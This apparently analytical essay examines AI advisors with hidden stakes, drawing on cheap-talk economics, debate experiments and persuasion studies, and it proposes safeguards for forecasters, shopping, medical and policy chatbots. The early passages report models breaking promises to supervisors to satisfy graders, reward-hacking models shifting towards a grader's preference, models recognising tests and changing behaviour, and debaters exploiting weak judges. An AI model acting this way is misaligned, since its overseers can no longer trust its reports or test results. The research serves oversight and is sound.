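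Another experiment tested whether a model would keep a promise when the grader rewarded one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted another. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its work. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished work and the leadership wanted honesty. It did so 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished work. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 points (±7) in the early version to 78 points (±5) in the late one, with about 300 trials in each condition, so chance can't explain the increase.

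The method also measured larger shifts in models whose training had rewarded cheating. An ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted its coding style by an average of 33 points towards the grader's supposed preference, while a copy that had learned to cheat on coding tests shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

The developer of the newspaper's forecaster could adapt this test by teaching one copy that the grader rewards alarming forecasts while readers want cautious ones, teaching another copy the reverse, and comparing their forecasts for the same banks. If neither belief changed the forecasts, the result would be encouraging but hard to interpret, because the copies might not have recalled the training documents while forecasting. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. The same problem could explain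 why vigji did not find the effect in Olmo 3. The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single run, tested mostly on short programming tasks.

### What a clean result leaves open

A stake may show only in rare cases. If it affects one question in 1,000, a tester who asks 400 random questions has about a two-thirds chance of missing it. The tester is more likely to find it by concentrating on close decisions. Chu and Hou (*Incumbent Advantage*, 2026) found that three models always recommended well-known skincare brands when every product had the same specifications, but stopped doing so when a competitor's rating was less than a tenth of a star higher. Migliarini and colleagues likewise found the most bias where the new system was only slightly better. A test in which one option was clearly superior would have missed the bias in nearly all of these models.

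Chu and Hou's result also shows that comparing models can miss a bias they share. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash all favoured the famous brands, so a tester who used one of them as the neutral standard for another would have found nothing wrong. Gupta and colleagues had a similar problem when they instructed a Claude model to promote itself. Their automated test failed to distinguish it from the ordinary version, because the ordinary version promoted itself about as often.

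Comparing models still helps separate loyalty to the developer from a general preference for its brand. Suppose the chatbot favours its developer's subscription by 8 points and a rival company's model favours it by 6. Loyalty might then account for only the 2-point difference, which has a margin of error of about 10 points with 400 trials in each group.

A model may also recognise the test. According to *Overview*, another summary of the report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from one safety audit. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned this possibility significantly more often than earlier models. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a prompt describing a conflict between the grader and the user as a test, and wrote the code the way the user wanted.

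Recognising a test can change a model's results considerably. When Migliarini and colleagues told the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was in an evaluation, its self-preservation rate fell from 33% to 20%. They also suppressed the internal signal associated with recognising a test in two models, but the rate didn't rise in either, so there was no sign that recognition had been hiding a larger bias in them. They couldn't do this with Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a low rate and often mentioned its own conflict of interest.

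A tester can make the advisor less likely to recognize a test by starting from real customers' questions, changing only the names, and putting the two versions of each question in separate conversations. This works better for shopping questions than for questions about replacing the model, which few customers ask.

### Records and internal states

Matched questions can reveal an 8-point gap but not its cause. The developer's records might show that it had trained the model on the company's own marketing, rewarded it for sales, or tried several versions and released the one that sold the most subscriptions. Removing the marketing text would do little to close the gap if the choice of version had caused it. Records can also expose a stake that no test question triggered, such as a bonus for sales in one rare kind of conversation. An inspector has to look for consequence invariance in the training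 process because it can't be established from answers alone.

But the records don't show what the model learned from its rewards. Examining its internal states can help show this. Højmark and colleagues describe work by Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The monitor found these signs even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading, so someone reading only the reasoning would have missed them.

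Awareness of a grader isn't a stake by itself, because a careful forecaster may also know who will check her work. Experiments that alter the model's internal representation of the grader provide stronger evidence. Anthropic found that weakening this representation in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model had been using the representation to earn reward. Researchers can run such experiments only on representations they know how to look for, and they need access to the model that a newspaper rarely has.

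The newspaper could make an independent inspection a condition of buying the forecasts. It should also repeat its own matched questions whenever the developer updates the model, since a new version may have a stake that the old one lacked.

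## Deciding when to bar a stake

The shopkeeper whose chatbot favours its developer's subscription by 8 points can keep using the chatbot. She could use it for everything except choosing AI subscriptions, ask a rival company's chatbot as well, or allow for the slant when she reads the answer. Any of these would probably be enough for a subscription at $30 a month, but a hospital choosing software for its emergency department would need a stricter safeguard.

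### Six responses

Someone who finds that an AI advisor has a stake in the outcome can bar the stake, have the system decline the question, offset the stake, disclose it, set opposed advisors against each other, or give the advisor a share in the user's result. Each of these options has requirements that may not be met.

| Response | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bar the stake | Someone with the power to remove it | Nobody knows about the stake, or it pays for the service |
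| Decline the question | Another advisor to turn to | The other advisors have the same stake, or silence does harm |
| Offset the stake | A good estimate of its size | The stake is a preference acquired in training |
| Disclose the stake | A user who can discount the advice or go elsewhere | The user follows the advice anyway |
| Oppose the advisors | Stakes that really conflict, and a user who can judge the arguments | The advisors share an interest |
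| Share the user's result | A result that the user can measure | Other people bear the cost |

Whether to bar a stake depends on its size, whether the user can check the advice, how many people act on the advice, and whether they can undo the outcome. Size is easy to misjudge, because a stake that is trivial in one decision can make advice worthless in another.

### What a stake costs

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much an advisor can credibly say when the user knows about the advisor's stake but can't check the advice. Economists call advice *cheap talk* when the advisor loses nothing by giving it and the user can't check it.

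Suppose an insurance agent's customer needs between nothing and $100,000 of cover, with every amount equally likely. Only the agent knows the amount. He always wants her to buy $10,000 more than she needs, which is a bias of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each person's loss is the squared difference between the amount she buys and the amount that person prefers.

The agent can't credibly name the exact amount. If she believed him, he would add $10,000 to it, and if she subtracted $10,000 to correct for this, he would add $20,000, and so on. But he can credibly tell her whether she needs more or less than $30,000. She then buys the middle of the range he indicates, either $15,000 or $65,000. If she needs exactly $30,000, he would like her to buy $40,000, which is equally far from both policies. He therefore prefers the small policy when she needs less than $30,000 and the large one when she needs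 more, so he gains nothing by lying.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, gives the general rule. If *b* is the bias and the cut-offs between ranges are *θ*₁, *θ*₂ and so on, with *θ*₀ = 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top, then

*θ*ₙ₊₁ = 2*θ*ₙ − *θ*ₙ₋₁ + 4*b*

With two ranges, this becomes 1 = 2*θ*₁ + 4*b*, so the cut-off is ½ − 2*b*. If the bias is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. If the bias is 0.25, the cut-off is zero and the agent can convey nothing.

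Without advice, the customer would buy $50,000 of cover, and her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) would be about $28,900. The agent's advice reduces it to about $17,600. An agent with a bias of only $1,000 would still leave her with a typical error of about $5,700, because he could tell her only which of seven ranges her need fell into. A small stake can therefore cause an error several times its size.

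How much a stake harms advice depends on the size of the bias compared with the user's uncertainty. If the customer already knew that she needed less than $40,000, a bias of $10,000 would be a quarter of the range, and the agent could tell her nothing useful. Wolitzky points out that the agent also loses from vague advice, since he too wants her policy to be roughly right. A firm may therefore profit from giving up its commissions, if its customers can see that it has done so.

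In the model, disclosure can also hurt a customer, for reasons unrelated to psychology. If she doesn't know about an agent's $10,000 bias and takes the agent's word, she buys $10,000 too much, which is a smaller error than the $17,600 she can expect when she knows. Disclosure does protect her against large stakes, because trusting an agent with a hidden $50,000 bias would leave her worse off than having no agent.

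If the agent's bias is small and known, she would do better still to let him choose the policy, up to a cap of $90,000. She would then never be off by more than $10,000. Applying this to an AI system whose bias nobody has measured would be reckless, because the argument depends on the bias being small.

### When the user can check

Advice is much less vulnerable to a stake if the user can verify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which an advisor can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose the insurance agent can show the customer an official valuation of her property. If he doesn't, she will assume the valuation is low, so he will show her any valuation higher than she would otherwise assume. She then lowers her estimate of the ones he hides even further, until he has a reason to show nearly all of them.

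A trader who has bet against a bank may have worked harder than anyone to find its hidden losses. Readers can judge the loan documents for themselves if she publishes them, but they have to trust her if she publishes only a 90% forecast of a run.

Consulting the same advisor repeatedly can partly replace checking each answer. *A Theory of Advocates* describes a planner who consults the same biased advocate on a series of decisions and learns how accurate the advocate is, which gives the advocate some reason to restrain himself. This would help someone who asks a travel assistant about fares every week, but not someone who asks once whether her bank will fail.

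Users may also check an AI's advice less than they could. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, which made arguing with it seem pointless.

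### The case for leaving stakes in place

A stake can pay for work that nobody would otherwise do. Commissions fund free shopping assistants, and the trader probably wouldn't have spent months reading loan documents if she couldn't profit from what she found. The retired banker on the train had no such reason to do any research.

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) developed this into an argument for opposed advisors. Suppose a town is deciding whether to expand or close its airport. It can't observe how hard an investigator works, and it can reward her only according to its decision. The town expands the airport if she finds only evidence for expansion, closes it if she finds only evidence for closure, and leaves it as it is if she finds both or neither.

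If a town pays an adviser $1,000 whenever it decides to expand or close its airport, she will want to stop after finding evidence for one side. If there is a 50% chance that further work would uncover equally good evidence for the other side, and so lead the town to change nothing, continuing would cost her $500 on average. If the town pays her for leaving the airport alone, she can earn the money by doing nothing. The town can avoid this by hiring one advocate for expansion and another for closure, because each gains from finding evidence that the other would prefer not to find. This may also save money, since *Partisan Advocates* finds that people who already favour one side cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially as opposed advocates.

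The effort part of this argument is weaker for AI. A model doesn't need a bonus to read more, and its owner can tell it to research both sides and can check a log of what it read. But two opposed models might still expose each other's omissions, and researchers have tested this.

In AI *debate*, two systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten unfamiliar technologies. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the technology. Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer, which might be right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

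That is a real gain, but 57.6% is still close to chance. Groups of human judges did better, reaching 65.3% with weighted votes. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not statistically significant.

Carro and colleagues also review earlier work, in which judges did not consistently do better with debate than alone unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Debaters trained to win over a weaker judge also learned to exploit its mistakes. Opposition may help less as the advisors improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight methods in which debate had the highest success rate, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

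These experiments mostly compare two opposed advocates with a single advocate, which is a weak baseline. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that human judges made many of their mistakes because a lone advocate had obscured the relevant evidence. A customer using a sponsored chatbot is in much the same position, and a rival's chatbot might well help her. But the results don't show that two advocates are better than one competent advisor with no stake. Where such an advisor is available, the case for using advocates instead is mostly theoretical.

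### Does concern for the user count?

The other argument for allowing stakes is that many people want an advisor who cares how they fare. Caring about someone is a stake under the definition used so far, so a strict ban would exclude a doctor who wants her patient to live.

Crawford and Sobel's model suggests a better test for barring a stake, which is the size of *b*, the gap between what the advisor wants and what the user wants. Even the model's unbiased advisor has a stake, since he is worse off when the user chooses poorly, but the damage comes from the gap. Wolitzky notes that if their interests coincide completely, the advisor can credibly reveal everything. A designer can thus permit concern for the user when the advisor wants what the user wants, but the advisor's wish to help is not enough to establish that.

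A doctor may care more about survival than her patient, who would rather have three good months at home than six in hospital. If she always wants treatment to be more aggressive than he would choose, by a tenth of the range, she is in the same position as the insurance agent. A patient who knows this will learn from her only whether his illness is on the mild side or the serious side.

Even an advisor that shares all the user's goals may mislead him. For example, a doctor may give a patient an overly hopeful prognosis so that he keeps taking his pills. He may be better off this time, but he can't rely on her next prognosis.

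It is also hard to train an AI to care about users without rewarding it for pleasing them, and that kind of reward is how chatbots learned to flatter. It is probably safest to keep concern for the user out of the forecast. A disinterested predictor would estimate the result of each treatment, and a separate system would help the patient compare the treatments according to his own priorities. The second system could be gentle and raise questions he had not thought to ask, but it couldn't change the estimates.

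### How much harm a hidden stake does

Many proposals to bar stakes rest on the fear that an AI with a hidden purpose could change what people think without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

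The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an open argument. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report such experiments, in which AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. But Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, points out that the donations in one of them were only fractions of a pound. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for similar effects outside the laboratory and found no evidence of them.

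So a hidden political stake in an ordinary chatbot looks less dangerous than many people feared, but a 1-point effect could still matter in a close vote. If 3 million voters used the same chatbot and it shifted their votes as much as it shifted opinions in the experiment, about 30,000 people would change sides. Nobody has tested whether it would shift votes that much.

The finding is weaker evidence about advisors. The covert chatbot had to wait for a subject to come up, whereas someone who asks an advisor which flight to book has invited a recommendation and intends to act on it. People also hold political opinions more firmly than opinions about airlines.

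Removing an advisor's stake also does not remove its influence. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations designed to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. An AI that only supplied facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), conversations also changed opinions when the model had no instruction to push them either way. An advisor with no stake can therefore still mislead many people by mistake, but it has no reason to err always in the same direction.

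Some of this influence wears off. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the effect of an AI that had argued for a conspiracy theory. But somebody has to notice the problem before correcting it, and a correction won't recover money a reader has already lost.

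Costello and colleagues also found that telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. If a company can't or won't remove a stake, enforcing accuracy may prevent much of the harm. But it would not have helped the customers whose travel assistant described the sponsored flight truthfully and left out the price.

### An election forecaster

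A public election forecast calls for the strictest treatment. Millions of people may see it, some will decide whether to vote because of it, and they can't undo the result for years. They also can't check the forecast, since a 70% chance is compatible with either candidate winning.

The forecasting company should have no bets on the election and no ties to a party. If it makes its money by trading on its forecasts, it should choose between trading on an election and publishing forecasts of it. Disclosing a bet is a poor substitute, because readers who learn that the owner has bet on one candidate still don't know how far to adjust the forecast. Giving the company a share in the user's result makes no sense when users want opposite results.

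Developers should also train the forecaster on past elections and not reward it for accuracy on the current one, because that reward would give it a small stake in the race being predictable. If several different forecasts would each come true if published, the company should publish its rule for choosing among them before the campaign starts. Rival forecasters are still useful, mainly because a strange number from one is easier to spot when another publishes its polls and methods.

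### A shopping assistant

The case for barring a stake is weak for most purchases, because the customer can compare prices, the decision affects mainly her, and she can often return what she bought. Barring every commission might shut down a service she finds useful.

Commissions would be better if they were the same for every product. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to a buyer who will take at most one. The seller knows both values and wants only to make a sale. Since she earns the same from either good, she can credibly say which is better. Her advice raises the chance of a sale from one half to two-thirds and also benefits the buyer. If one good paid her more, she would be tempted to recommend it too often.

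The commission has to be a fixed sum, because a percentage rewards the assistant for recommending expensive goods. Even a fixed sum gives the assistant a reason to recommend a purchase when the customer needs nothing, so the site should still disclose the commission. The timing of the disclosure may matter. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) reviews research in which people rarely noticed manipulative turns in a conversation, but complied less when they were warned at the right moment.

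This leniency shouldn't extend to everything a shopping assistant might sell. Someone who needs money for insulin may have no time to compare lenders, and a payday loan can leave her in debt for months. For such loans, the site should bar the stake by refusing payment from lenders. A regulator also has more reason than any single customer to care about small overcharges, since a company has a million euros to gain by overcharging a million shoppers one euro each.

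### A medical advisor

A patient usually can't check medical advice and may not be able to undo a treatment. An AI that many hospitals use could repeat the same slant in all of them. If a drug company's payments changed one recommendation in 100, they would change 10,000 in a million. Hospitals should bar payments from anyone who sells treatments, and check that the developer didn't train the model on those sellers' marketing.

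Refusing to answer is a bad general remedy, because some patients have nobody else to ask and delay can be dangerous. Rewarding the advisor for results is not much better. A reward based on survival would lead it to recommend aggressive treatment even to patients who would rather go home, and one based on patient satisfaction would teach it to give hopeful prognoses.

Separating the disinterested predictor from the system that helps the patient decide is most useful here. For a serious operation, the patient should also get a second opinion from a doctor or a differently trained model. The two advisors need to be prone to different mistakes, but they don't need opposite stakes.

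### An AI asked about regulating AI

Suppose a legislator asks a chatbot whether to require licences for developers of powerful AI. The chatbot's developer may have billions of dollars at stake, and the model might have acquired a preference of its own. The legislator can't easily check a prediction about a law that doesn't exist yet. Many of her colleagues may ask the same question, and a law can shape an industry for years before anyone repeals it.

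The criteria used so far imply that someone should bar the stake, but it is hard to see who could. A developer can't give up its interest in how it is regulated. A judge who owns shares in a company can pass the case to a colleague, but most of the other chatbots a legislator could use come from companies with similar interests. A nonprofit's model would avoid the commercial stake, though its builders may still have strong views about AI.

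If the chatbot refused to discuss the subject at all, she would lose help with a technical question, which might suit a developer that preferred legislators to know less. It makes more sense for the chatbot to base how it answers on what she can check. It can explain what the bill requires and quote the text. It can predict the bill's effects if it gives its evidence and discloses its developer's interest. When she asks how to vote, it should present the strongest arguments on each side without making a recommendation.

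Opposed advisors could help with those arguments, but two chatbots from companies that both dislike the bill are not really opposed, even if one is told to defend it. Critics of the industry should prepare the case for licences, or at least review it. *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu, 2017) shows that a user does best with advisors whose biases are small and point in opposite directions, and that even these advisors won't reveal everything. Because the interests here are large, she should expect her advisors to reveal less.

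The chatbot's developer could also publish a single set of the chatbot's answers to the main questions about the bill and give them to everyone. Wolitzky notes that a public statement can be credible where private ones would not be, if one audience suspects the speaker of exaggerating and another suspects the speaker of understating. A chatbot that answered privately could please both campaigners and businesses by telling campaigners the bill was strong and businesses that it was harmless. If everyone saw the same answer, either side could point out what was wrong with it.
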